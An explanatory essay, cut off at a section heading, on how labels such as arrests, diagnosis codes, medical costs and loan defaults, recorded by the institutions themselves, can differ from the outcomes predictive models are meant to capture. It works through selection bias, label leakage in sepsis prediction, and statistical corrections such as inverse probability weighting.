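# When ground-truth labels come from the institutions an AI model is meant to assist

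## How arrests, diagnoses and loan defaults become training labels

Developers adjust a predictive model until it can predict the recorded outcomes of past cases from the known facts, then test it on other past cases that they held back. They often call the recorded outcomes "ground truth". The name does little harm when the task is to spot cats in photographs, because anyone can look at the photograph again. It does more harm when courts, hospitals, banks, police forces and tax offices use models to predict who will offend, who is ill or who will repay, because these institutions also produced the records from which the models learn, through decisions such as making an arrest, ordering a test or granting a loan. A model can match such records closely and still be wrong about the offence, the illness or the ability to repay. Similar trouble arises when the records are people's ratings of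 an AI system's answers.

The target, Y*, is what the decision-maker wants to know. The label, Y, is the recorded outcome on which developers train and test the model. Proxy labels, which stand in for a target without fully matching it, are common in these fields. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) pairs targets with their proxies: medical need with the cost of medical care, recidivism (a return to crime) with re-arrest, creditworthiness with loan default, and job performance with a supervisor's reviews. The gap between Y* and Y builds up through a series of human decisions.

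### From an offence to an arrest

After a burglary, the victim first decides whether to call the police. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics runs a yearly survey that asks people about crimes they have suffered, reported or not. Using that survey, *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that police learned of 48 percent of violent victimizations and 30 percent of property victimizations. Some victims don't report a crime because they fear reprisal or don't want to get the offender into trouble, and others because they think the police could not or would not help. The reporting rate also depends heavily on the offence. Police learned of 75 percent of motor vehicle thefts, 41 percent of burglaries and 25 percent of other thefts, so the mix of crimes in police files already differs from the mix of crimes committed.

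Next the police decide how to classify the report and how much effort to put into it. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), agencies cleared 47.4 percent of reported violent crimes and 17.4 percent of reported property crimes, meaning that they made an arrest or closed the case by "exceptional means", for instance because the suspect had died. Multiplying the survey's percentages by the FBI's would not give the share of crimes that end in arrest, because the survey includes simple assault and leaves out murder, whose victims cannot be interviewed, while the FBI's violent crime total does the opposite. Even so, the figures suggest that most property crime does not lead to an arrest.

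Some offences, such as drug possession, usually have no victim to report them, so police record them where officers happen to search. Police also sometimes arrest the wrong person, so some arrest records are for people who did not commit the offence.

After the arrest, a prosecutor chooses the charge and may reduce it in a plea bargain. Finally, a developer decides whether a "yes" in the dataset means any new arrest or only one for violence, and whether to count arrests within two years or some other period.

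In a 1963 paper, translated into Spanish as *Una nota sobre los usos de las estadísticas oficiales* (2012), the sociologists John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel distinguished the processes that produce behaviour from those that produce rates of behaviour. They argued that a crime rate is an index of what an organisation does when it defines, classifies and records people as offenders. They cited two Californian communities of about 100,000 people each. The one with slightly more inhabitants and more adult crime had 3,200 confirmed or suspected juvenile cases and two officers working on juvenile justice. The other had about 8,000 cases and five officers.

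That comparison is only suggestive. It was a preliminary finding from two places, and without a separate measure of what the teenagers were doing, nobody can rule out that the second community had more delinquency. Kitsuse and Cicourel also did not deny that the behaviour was real. A modest version of their point still matters for modelling, because a model trained on arrests learns police activity and criminal conduct mixed together, with nothing in the data to separate them.

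### From an illness to a billing code

A medical record begins when a person who feels unwell sees a doctor; those who stay at home leave no record. The doctor then decides whether to test. This is the first example of the decision, D, the institution's past action in a case. It also depends on whoever set the threshold for further investigation. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer, where doctors recommend a biopsy only if a blood test for prostate-specific antigen is above a cut-off such as 4 ng/ml. Men below the cut-off may also have cancer, but hardly any of them are checked.

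If the test finds something, a doctor interprets the result and writes down a diagnosis, which the doctor or a clerk translates into a billing code. Years later, a researcher defines "ill" using a set of these codes, a laboratory value, or even the cost of care. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* recommends that dataset makers document who chose the labels and how they generated them, and flag any label that relied on individual discretion or a proxy.

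These choices directly affect the metrics people use to judge a model. The most common is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Error rates require a cut-off score above which the model flags a case. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of positive cases it misses. Here are eight invented patients, of whom the doctors tested only the three with the highest scores.

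| Patient | Model's score | Ill (Y*) | Tested (D) | Diagnosis on file (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.8 | no | yes | no |
| 3 | 0.7 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.6 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | 0.4 | no | no | no |
| 6 | 0.3 | yes | no | no |
| 7 | 0.2 | no | no | no |
| 8 | 0.1 | no | no | no |

Four ill and four healthy patients make 16 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. Judged against the patients' true conditions, the model gives the ill patient the higher score in 12 of those pairs, so its AUROC is 0.75. With a cut-off of 0.5, it wrongly flags patient 2 and misses patient 6, so its false positive and false negative rates are both 25 percent.

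A researcher who has only the file cannot do this calculation, and her results for the same model and patients depend on how she handles the untested ones. If she treats everyone without a diagnosis as healthy, she has two positives and six negatives, and the AUROC rises to 11 out of 12, or 0.92. The false negative rate falls to zero because no one tested patient 6, whom the model missed. If she is more careful and keeps only the three tested patients, the AUROC drops to 0.5, the false positive rate is 100 percent, and the false negative rate is still zero.

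Medical statisticians call the distortion in that last calculation verification bias, which Begg and Greenes analysed in 1983. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that when only patients with a positive result go on to the definitive test, researchers see too few false negatives and too many false positives. It also describes a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, 57 had the definitive X-ray of the blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers used a weaker standard, the absence of any sign of an embolism during follow-up.

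Begg and Greenes also proposed a correction, which assumes that the rate of disease among verified patients with a given test result is the same for unverified patients with that result. The calculation is easy, and many researchers have used it. But the assumption can fail if doctors chose which patients to send for verification for reasons that aren't in the data. And when there are few false negatives, the correction depends on a handful of patients, a weakness shown by the simulations in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*.

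### From a missed payment to a default

A lender's file starts with the decision to approve or refuse the applicant. If the lender approves the loan, it also sets the amount and the interest rate, which affect how hard the loan is to repay. When a borrower misses a payment, the lender may wait, telephone, or agree to a new schedule. It classes the loan as a default only once the payment is late by a set number of days, often 90. Two borrowers in the same financial trouble can therefore get different labels because only one of them got a new schedule.

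Dataset builders remove further cases. *Peer-to-peer loan acceptance and default prediction with artificial intelligence* used public files from Lending Club, an American online lender, for 2007 to 2017. One file held over 16 million rejected applications with nine features each, and the other held over 1.6 million accepted loans, originally with 150 features. The researchers dropped almost 800,000 accepted loans that were still running and had no final outcome. That left about 800,000 loans that could be used to learn about default, since the rejected applications had no repayment outcomes.

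A bank wants a model for everyone who applies, but it knows the repayment behaviour only of the applicants it accepted. Credit analysts have worried about this problem for decades, and they call estimating how the refused applicants would have behaved "reject inference". *Can reject inference ever work?* (Hand and Henley, 1993) reviews the methods. Some extrapolate from a model of accepted applicants to the rejected ones, some use the distribution of the rejected applicants' characteristics, and some bring in outside information. The paper concludes that using this distribution cannot help without additional assumptions. A bank may know that the people it turned away had lower incomes and shorter credit histories, but it cannot tell from this alone whether they would have repaid.

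### The bail decision

Researchers return to bail most often because a single decision determines so much of what is recorded. After an arrest, a US judge can release the defendant without conditions, release them under conditions such as supervision, set money bail, or order detention before trial (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). Most analyses reduce these options to release or detain. Because the law presumes the defendant innocent, detention should be for those at greatest risk of missing their court date or committing another crime. Risk assessment tools are designed to predict those two events.

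The model uses recorded features (X), such as age, the current charge and earlier arrests. The judge sees these as well as unrecorded information (Z), perhaps how the defendant answers a question or whether a relative has come to court. The judge's decision (D) is to release or detain the defendant. After a release, the court learns whether the defendant came back, and the police may make a new arrest. Failure to appear is the better label because the court observes it directly, whereas a new arrest depends on the chain of victims, officers and prosecutors described above.

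If a judge detains a defendant, there is no behaviour on release to record. What the defendant would have done if released is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened in a case under a decision that nobody took. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) uses this example to make the same point. Whether a refused loan applicant would have repaid is also counterfactual. An untested patient's case is different because the patient was already ill or healthy, and a doctor could in principle have found out which without changing the patient's condition.

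Lakkaraju and colleagues gave this pattern its current name in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). The people whose decisions a model is supposed to improve on also determine which outcomes the data contain. Judges release the defendants they think are safe, partly based on information the data don't record, so the cases with outcomes are not a random sample. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (2025), D'Amour still identifies the core problem as evaluation data coming from the decision system that the new tool should improve.

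### One diagram and four failures

Guerdan and colleagues put these pieces into a causal diagram, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. Arrows run from X and Z to the decision D. When an algorithm takes part, D has a human part and a machine part, and only the human part receives an arrow from Z. Another arrow runs from D to the outcomes, which are the target Y* and the label Y. A shaded box encloses the step from Y* to Y, which they call the measurement model. It consists of the assumptions, usually unstated, that let Y stand in for Y*. Lines without arrowheads join X and Z to the outcomes because the direction of influence varies. For example, a risk factor in a patient's medical history can cause a disease, but a disease can also lead to an entry in that history.

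The shaded box represents mismeasurement, in which the recorded label Y differs from Y*, the outcome of interest. For example, a hospital may have an outcome recorded for every patient, but the record shows the cost of care when the hospital wanted to know the need for care. This can happen even when the decision has no effect on the outcome, as when people rate online comments for toxicity. Ordinary testing does not detect mismeasurement, because developers can check predictions of Y against new cases but have no data on Y*, so a high score doesn't show whether Y is a good measure of Y*.

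Selection concerns gaps in Y. X and Z determined the decision, which in turn determined who has an outcome on file, so people with recorded outcomes differ from people without them. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish between selective labels, which are the gaps themselves, and selection bias, which is the uneven way past decisions produced them. Confounding arises when Z influenced both the decision and the outcome, in which case adjusting for X alone cannot fully correct the problem. Perfectly accurate labels would not help, because some people would still have no label.

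The arrow from D to the outcomes represents decisions that change what happens. Suppose a hospital enrols a patient in a treatment programme, and the patient's health improves while their costs go up. Both records are complete and correct, but the label and the target have moved in opposite directions. A model that learns from these records without accounting for the programme will misjudge how the next such patient would fare without it.

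The diagram cannot show feedback because it has to be acyclic, meaning that no path of arrows may lead back to its starting point. Guerdan and colleagues leave loops to settings in which decisions follow one another over time. Policing is such a setting. Police use a model trained on arrests to decide where to send officers, the officers make arrests there, and those arrests go into the training data for the next version of the model. Showing this loop requires a second copy of the diagram, with arrows from D in the first copy to X and Y in the second.

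## Labels that measure something other than the intended target

Suppose a clerk loses 30 percent of a state's arrest records at random. A model trained on the remaining records will underestimate everyone's chance of arrest, but it will still rank people in the right order, because the losses were unrelated to who they were. If the clerk instead loses half the records from one city and none from anywhere else, the model will learn that people from that city are safer, if anything in the data indicates where they live.

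Label bias is a systematic difference between the label (Y) and the target (Y*). According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, more data only makes a model better at capturing the flawed label. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) points out that test cases labelled by the same process share the flaw. Finding out how much the label differs from the target, and for whom, requires measuring the target itself or something closer to it than the label.

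### Violent offences and violent arrests

Critics of arrest data usually focus on drug and traffic offences, because police choose where to look for them. Many people who validate risk assessment tools have therefore turned to arrests for violence, which they regard as much closer to actual offending. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) sets out a good case for this view before testing it. The racial mix of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches the mix in arrest data. Several analyses of violent crimes known to the police found that officers arrested Black offenders less often than White ones, whereas one would expect the opposite if arrests exaggerated Black offending. Police also have far less discretion over violent crimes than over minor ones. Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein concluded in 2018 that violent arrests could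 be an almost racially unbiased measure of involvement in crime.

Fogliato and colleagues used incident reports that police agencies in 16 US states sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White, and dropped those that police had closed by exceptional means. The arrest rate is the share of incidents that led to an arrest.

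| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Most of the gap in arrest rates between Black and White offenders for robbery and assault comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, they made an arrest in 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Within each place, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis had 51 percent of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5 percent of those with a White offender. Its low arrest rate therefore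 lowers the state's figure for Black offenders and hardly affects the figure for White offenders. Detroit has the same effect in Michigan. Its arrest rate was 20 percent, compared with 43 percent in the rest of the state, and it had 36 percent of the incidents with Black offenders and 2 percent of those with White offenders. Some of the gap remained within individual police agencies.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true, for why police would make fewer arrests where more of the offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, as they usually are when the offender is Black. Or residents who distrust the police, often after years of heavy-handed policing, may be less willing to help them identify a suspect. The data can't be used to settle this because they don't include how far people cooperated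 in each incident. Differences in reporting could also play a part, since an agency that doesn't report incidents without an arrest will appear to solve nearly every crime. When the researchers used regression to adjust for weapons, injuries and other circumstances, the estimated effect of the offender's race changed in size, and even in direction, depending on which crimes they included. They concluded that such a regression cannot isolate the effect of race.

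Part of the case for violent arrests still holds, because these figures don't suggest that such arrests overstate Black offending on average. But a risk score is about one person, and individual scores can be badly wrong even when national averages match. If a person in Memphis and a person in Nashville each have a 40 percent chance of committing one simple assault, their chances of arrest at the rates above are about 10 and 22 percent. A model that predicted arrest perfectly would rate the Nashville resident as about twice the risk. The true arrest rates are probably lower, because the data leave out unreported crimes.

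The chance of arrest also depends on the type of offence. Rape leads to an arrest so rarely that a tool trained on all violent arrests may underestimate the risk from people who are likely to commit it. The same distortions affect a defendant's earlier arrests, which most of these tools use as an input.

### When an extra feature makes a model worse

Telling the model where each person lives may not solve the problem. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding features can do harm when the label is biased. Many developers favour giving a model every available feature because they assume that useful information will help and useless information will do no harm.

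Here is their argument with invented numbers. Two people each have two past arrests. One lives where police make an arrest for every second offence, the other where they make one for every fifth. Two arrests then suggest about four past offences for the first person and ten for the second. Suppose people in both neighbourhoods commit six offences on average, and that over the next few years each person moves halfway towards that average, to five and eight offences. Police will arrest the first person about 2.5 times and the second about 1.6 times. A model that uses neighbourhood as a feature will correctly predict more arrests for the first person, but anyone who reads this as a forecast of crime will wrongly expect the first person to commit more offences. A model that uses only past arrests gives them equal scores, which is also wrong but doesn't reverse their order.

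The theorem makes this precise. Let X be the features already in the model and W the one that the developer is thinking of adding. The simple model, f(X), predicts the average label given X, and the complex model, f(X,W), predicts the average label given both. The difference between their mean squared errors on the target is

E[(f(X,W) − Y*)²] − E[(f(X) − Y*)²] = E[Var(Y | X)] − E[Var(Y | X,W)] − 2E[Cov(f(X,W), Y* | X)]

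A positive result means that the complex model is worse. The first two terms on the right give the improvement that W brings in predicting the label, which is never negative. This same amount adds to the error on the target, because W makes the predictions vary more, and variation that doesn't follow the target is error. Only the last term can offset that increase. If the complex model's predictions and the target are uncorrelated or negatively correlated among people with the same X, the simple model does at least as well, and strictly better whenever the two models differ.

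A corollary gives developers an easier rule for a single feature that enters the prediction linearly. The rule compares the feature's correlation with the label to its correlation with the target, among people with the same X. If the signs are opposite, or if the correlation with the target is zero, leaving the feature out lowers the error on the target. When label and target differ only by independent random noise, the conventional advice holds and more information generally helps.

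A developer can calculate the correlation with the label but usually not the correlation with the target, Y*, because Y* is missing from the data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues illustrate this problem with 25,918 felony cases from a large US county between 2013 and 2019. They trained two models on real re-arrests. The simple model used age and number of earlier arrests, and the complex one also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Since nobody knows who went on to offend, they simulated offending under different assumptions about its link to district. The simple model had the higher AUROC on offending when people from heavily policed districts were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, and the complex model did when they were sufficiently more likely to offend. The choice between the models therefore depends on an assumption about how district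 relates to offending, and the simulation can't settle which model the county should use.

### Health costs and health needs

Medicine offers data on both the label and a reasonable measure of the target, which criminal justice rarely does. Many US health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the scores that one widely used algorithm gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year without using race as an input.

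The scores were fair when judged by costs, but not when judged by health. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and kidney function than White patients with the same scores. A simulation of a fairer selection replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, which raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

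Hospitals and insurers spend about $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so, as Obermeyer and colleagues put it, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health." All the patients had insurance, but poorer people can find it harder to get to a clinic or take time off work, and distrust or discrimination may also reduce the care that Black patients receive.

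Doctors had the final say on many patients and could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 percent Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and choosing those with the worst predicted health, 26.9 percent.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined health with cost, keeping the same inputs and training method. Changing the label reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758, without any special fairness technique. Some of this reduction was to be expected because the new label and the measure of bias both included health, and the result doesn't show that any patient received better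 care.

A hospital that has only cost data to train on may still benefit from leaving some features out of its model. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared two models that predicted cost, using a synthetic version of the same dataset released to protect patients' privacy. The complex model had 150 predictors, while the simple one had 128 because it left out past spending and demographic details. For every programme size they tried, the simple model enrolled more Black patients and found more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year, an outcome that was measured rather than simulated.

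### Diagnosis codes against charts and laboratory results

A count of chronic conditions is closer to health than a bill is, but it is also a label built from diagnosis codes. Researchers can check these codes against a patient's full chart or laboratory results. They report sensitivity, the share of ill patients who have the code, and positive predictive value, the share of patients with the code who are ill. *Accuracy of administrative data in ascertaining health conditions*, a 2026 review, gathered 280 such studies. The middle half of sensitivity estimates ranged from 44 to 91 percent, and the middle half of positive predictive values from 59 to 91 percent. Specificity, the share of healthy patients without the code, varied much less, at 90 to 99.6 percent.

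Diagnosis codes usually err by omission. *Characteristics of influenza, SARS-CoV-2, and RSV surveillance systems that utilise ICD-coded data*, a 2025 review, reports that codes at a children's hospital in Berlin identified only 39 percent of laboratory-confirmed influenza infections. In Japan, *Validation of Recorded Diagnoses of Acute Kidney Injury Among Surgical Patients* (2026) found that codes identified only 4.1 percent of patients with sudden kidney damage, though they were almost never assigned to patients without it (specificity was 99.9 percent). One reason it suggests is that Japanese hospitals are paid according to the main diagnosis, so doctors gain nothing financially by recording kidney damage as a complication. The omissions were also systematic, because the codes picked up severe cases more often than mild ones. A model trained on these codes would therefore learn mostly about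 severe cases that were recorded.

Chart review also has limits. *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement* describes a review of 920 charts from UCLA Health patients who had codes for 23 chronic conditions, done to check those codes. The reviewers drew 50 charts from the same pool to look for missed diagnoses, so they searched only among patients who already had a code for at least one chronic condition. If no doctor ever noticed an illness, it will be missing from the chart as well as from the codes.

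### Sepsis models that pick up a doctor's suspicion

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and hospitals want to catch it early because prompt treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital software, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis during a stay. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that when researchers there tested the first version in 2021, it sorted patients correctly only 63 percent of the time, a worse result than the company's own figures. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the difference to the company's label, which defined sepsis by billing codes alone, rather than to a mistake in its analysis (Medical Xpress, 2021).

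Timing mattered as much as the definition. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.87 when the researchers used every score up to discharge, and 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. When they also removed scores from after the first sign that staff suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The share of sepsis cases that the model flagged fell from 79 to 20 percent.

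The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotics as an input. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score. If the patient later meets the sepsis criteria, the model gets credit for a prediction that the doctor made. Kamran and colleagues call this label leakage. In 85 percent of the sepsis cases, some sign of treatment came before the criteria were met. Donna Tjandra, a coauthor, says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) that including data from after doctors suspect sepsis can make a model look strong without showing that it would help them.

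The AUROC of 0.47 may somewhat understate the model's performance. The researchers rated each stay by its highest score before the cut-off. A patient who never develops sepsis may have days of scores, while a patient with sepsis may have only a few hours, and that difference alone lowers the AUROC. Less information is also available early in any patient's stay. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

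The second version of Epic's sepsis model does much better on the same kind of test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and from 0.80 to 0.90 when they excluded scores from after the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, studied another health system using Sepsis-3, a definition common in research. They found no decline in AUROC before antibiotic or culture orders, but a fall from 0.89 to 0.75 before the first lactate order. Precision rose at the same time, so the mix of patients may also have changed. The second version seems to detect much more than the doctor's suspicion,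 though how much more may depend on the hospital.

Restricting the timing does not fix the label. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their study counted patients as sepsis cases only if they had both a culture and antibiotics at some point. An untreated patient with sepsis therefore counts as not having it. If the model flags that patient, the evaluation records a false alarm, even though a warning would have been most valuable for that patient.

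### The oracle test and comparison across labels

A thought experiment known as the oracle test can catch such problems before developers build anything. They imagine an oracle that predicts the label without error and consider what would still be wrong with acting on its predictions. An oracle for medical costs would still rank Black patients below equally ill White patients. An oracle for the Japanese kidney codes would miss 96 of every 100 cases. An oracle for treated sepsis would never warn staff about a patient whose sepsis they were going to miss.

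The test needs no data, and it separates problems that a better model could fix from problems that it couldn't. But it depends on people who know how the records were made, and they can guess wrong. Few would have predicted without data that police arrested White robbers at nearly twice the rate of Black ones. The test also doesn't show how large a problem is. Real models also differ from oracles in ways that matter. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found that a model can be worse at predicting the label but better at predicting the target.

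Comparing several labels can supply some of the missing numbers. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) suggests checking whether a proposed label predicts other related outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models on the same patients, each with a different label. For the top 3 percent of patients under each model, the table shows their share of each outcome and how many of them were Black. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

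| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, and none does terribly on the others. The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last, but a hospital that looked only at the three middle columns might think the choice of label hardly mattered. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) treats this freedom to choose a label as a general feature of prediction problems. For example, a lender's cut-off for default can affect which applicants look risky.

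Dutta and colleagues tested one sepsis model on 198,494 hospital visits, using three standard definitions of sepsis as the label. The model's scores had an AUROC of 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the definition used for public health surveillance. Depending on the definition, 1.2 to 2.9 percent of visits counted as sepsis. A hospital therefore learns little from a reported AUROC of 0.94 unless it also knows which definition the testers used.

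When labels disagree, at least one of them must measure the target poorly, but the comparison doesn't show which. Agreement is stronger evidence when the labels come from different sources, as when blood pressure readings and kidney tests supported the same conclusion as the diagnoses in the study of health costs. Labels that share an origin can agree even when they all measure the target poorly, so their agreement is weak evidence. Arrest, charge and conviction records, for example, would agree about many people because all three usually depend on a police officer having made the arrest.

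## Outcomes recorded only for the cases an institution selected

Comparing several labels does not help with people who have no label. Suppose 100 people apply for the same loan, and the bank's records for them are identical, including income and credit history. A loan officer meets each of them, approves 60 and refuses 40. Six of the 60 default. Sixteen of the 40 would have defaulted if approved, but nobody will ever find that out.

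The bank's data show a default rate of 10 percent for people with this record, while the true rate is 22 percent. A model trained on the data will predict a 10 percent risk for the next such applicant. Testing it on loans that the developers held back will also show a default rate of about 10 percent, because the officer chose those loans in the same way. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model and approves everyone whose predicted risk is under 15 percent, it will lend to all 100 and have 22 defaults instead of 6. The recorded rate is too low because the officer was good at identifying risky applicants. Those she refused were four times as likely to default as those she approved, and she distinguished between them using information that was not in the file.

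### Selection that a bank can correct for

An outcome Y is a selective label if the data contain it only for the cases the institution selected (D = 1), and selection depends on the recorded features X and possibly on unrecorded information Z. We assume for now that every recorded Y matches the target, to keep selection separate from mismeasurement. Selective labels are common. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists research on them in medical tests, child welfare, hiring, credit, financial audits, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

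A model trained on such data learns P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the risk among selected cases. The bank wants P(Y = 1 | X), the risk among everyone with the same record. An identity connects them:

P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1) × P(D = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0) × P(D = 0 | X)

For the 100 applicants, this is 0.22 = 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40. The bank's files contain every number on the right except the first 0.40, which is P(Y = 1 | X, D = 0), the default rate of the people it refused.

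Sometimes the bank can do without that number. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, set out the two standard conditions. The first, selection on observables, requires the outcome to be independent of the decision among people with the same record. Refused applicants would then have defaulted at the same rate as approved applicants with the same record, as if the officer had chosen among them by lot. Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random". The name is slightly confusing, because the gaps are random only among people with the same record. The second condition, positivity, requires every kind of case to have some chance of selection.

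Selection of this kind still distorts totals, but the bank can correct them. For example, a bank might have 100 applicants with steady jobs and 100 without. It approves 80 of the first group and 20 of the second, chosen at random within each group. Four of the 80 default and 6 of the 20 do, so the default rate among the 100 loans is 10 percent. But each approved applicant with a steady job represents 1.25 applicants (100/80), and each one without represents 5 (100/20). Weighting the defaults this way gives 4 × 1.25 + 6 × 5 = 35 defaults among 200 applicants, or 17.5 percent, which is the true rate. This method, called inverse probability weighting, gives each observed case the weight 1/P(D = 1 | X).

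The same idea can help a hospital decide whether to adopt a model developed elsewhere. Ulichney and Coston multiply each recorded case's weight by how common that kind of patient is at the new hospital relative to the old one. If a kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital, and the old hospital recorded outcomes for half of its patients of that kind, each recorded case counts four times. They combine the weights with a second model that estimates the prediction error for each kind of patient. In experiments with intensive care records, their estimates tracked the true error more closely than methods that corrected only for unrecorded outcomes or only for the difference in patients.

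All of this depends on the conditions holding. Ulichney and Coston note that researchers can partly check positivity in the data but cannot check selection on observables. For example, a bank that draws lots and a bank with a perceptive officer could have identical files, each with 60 approvals and 6 defaults.

### Selection that the data cannot reveal

Weighting leaves the estimated default rate for the 100 identical applicants at 10 percent. Based on the file, they all had the same 60 percent chance of approval, so every approved applicant gets the same weight. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a form of reject inference that fills in the missing outcomes with a model's predictions. This doesn't help either if the bank trains that model only on approved applicants. The model will assign 4 defaults to the 40 people refused, and the completed data will again show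 a 10 percent default rate.

The same problem arises in medicine when doctors decide whom to test partly from observations that are missing from the data. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) models a patient's risk as the sum of a part that depends on X and a part, Z, that only the doctor can see, such as how much pain the patient is in. The chance of a test rises with the total risk. Tested patients therefore have a different risk from untested patients with the same X, and collecting more data from tested patients will not reveal the size of that difference.

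A figure from outside the file can help. If the bank knew that 22 percent of all such applicants default, it could work out that 16 of the 40 it refused would have done so. Balachandar and colleagues applied this idea to 54,746 women aged 45 or under in the UK Biobank, a large medical research database. Over ten years, 51 percent of the women had a mammogram, and 3 percent of those received a breast cancer diagnosis. The researchers' model assumed, based on published statistics, that the rate among all the women was 2 percent. By the identity above, this implies a rate of roughly 1 percent among women who had no mammogram. However, an overall rate doesn't identify which of the untested women are at risk, so the statistical model has to estimate that.

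Positivity can also fail, even when all relevant information is recorded. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* points out, for example, that defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release before trial. If judges never release such defendants, computing the weight 1/P(D = 1 | X) requires dividing by zero. A model will still score them, but only by extrapolating from defendants charged with other crimes.

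These gaps matter to regulators as well as to banks and hospitals. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may overstate performance where it matters most, for instance if the people whom judges refused bail would not have offended. Even if a developer documented such a figure honestly and in full, it would cover only the defendants whom judges released.

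To learn about the cases it refused, an institution needs more than its ordinary records. It could accept some applicants at random, compare lenient decision-makers with strict ones, as the contraction method in *The Selective Labels Problem* does, or settle for bounds on the missing outcomes.

### How selective testing can reverse a ranking

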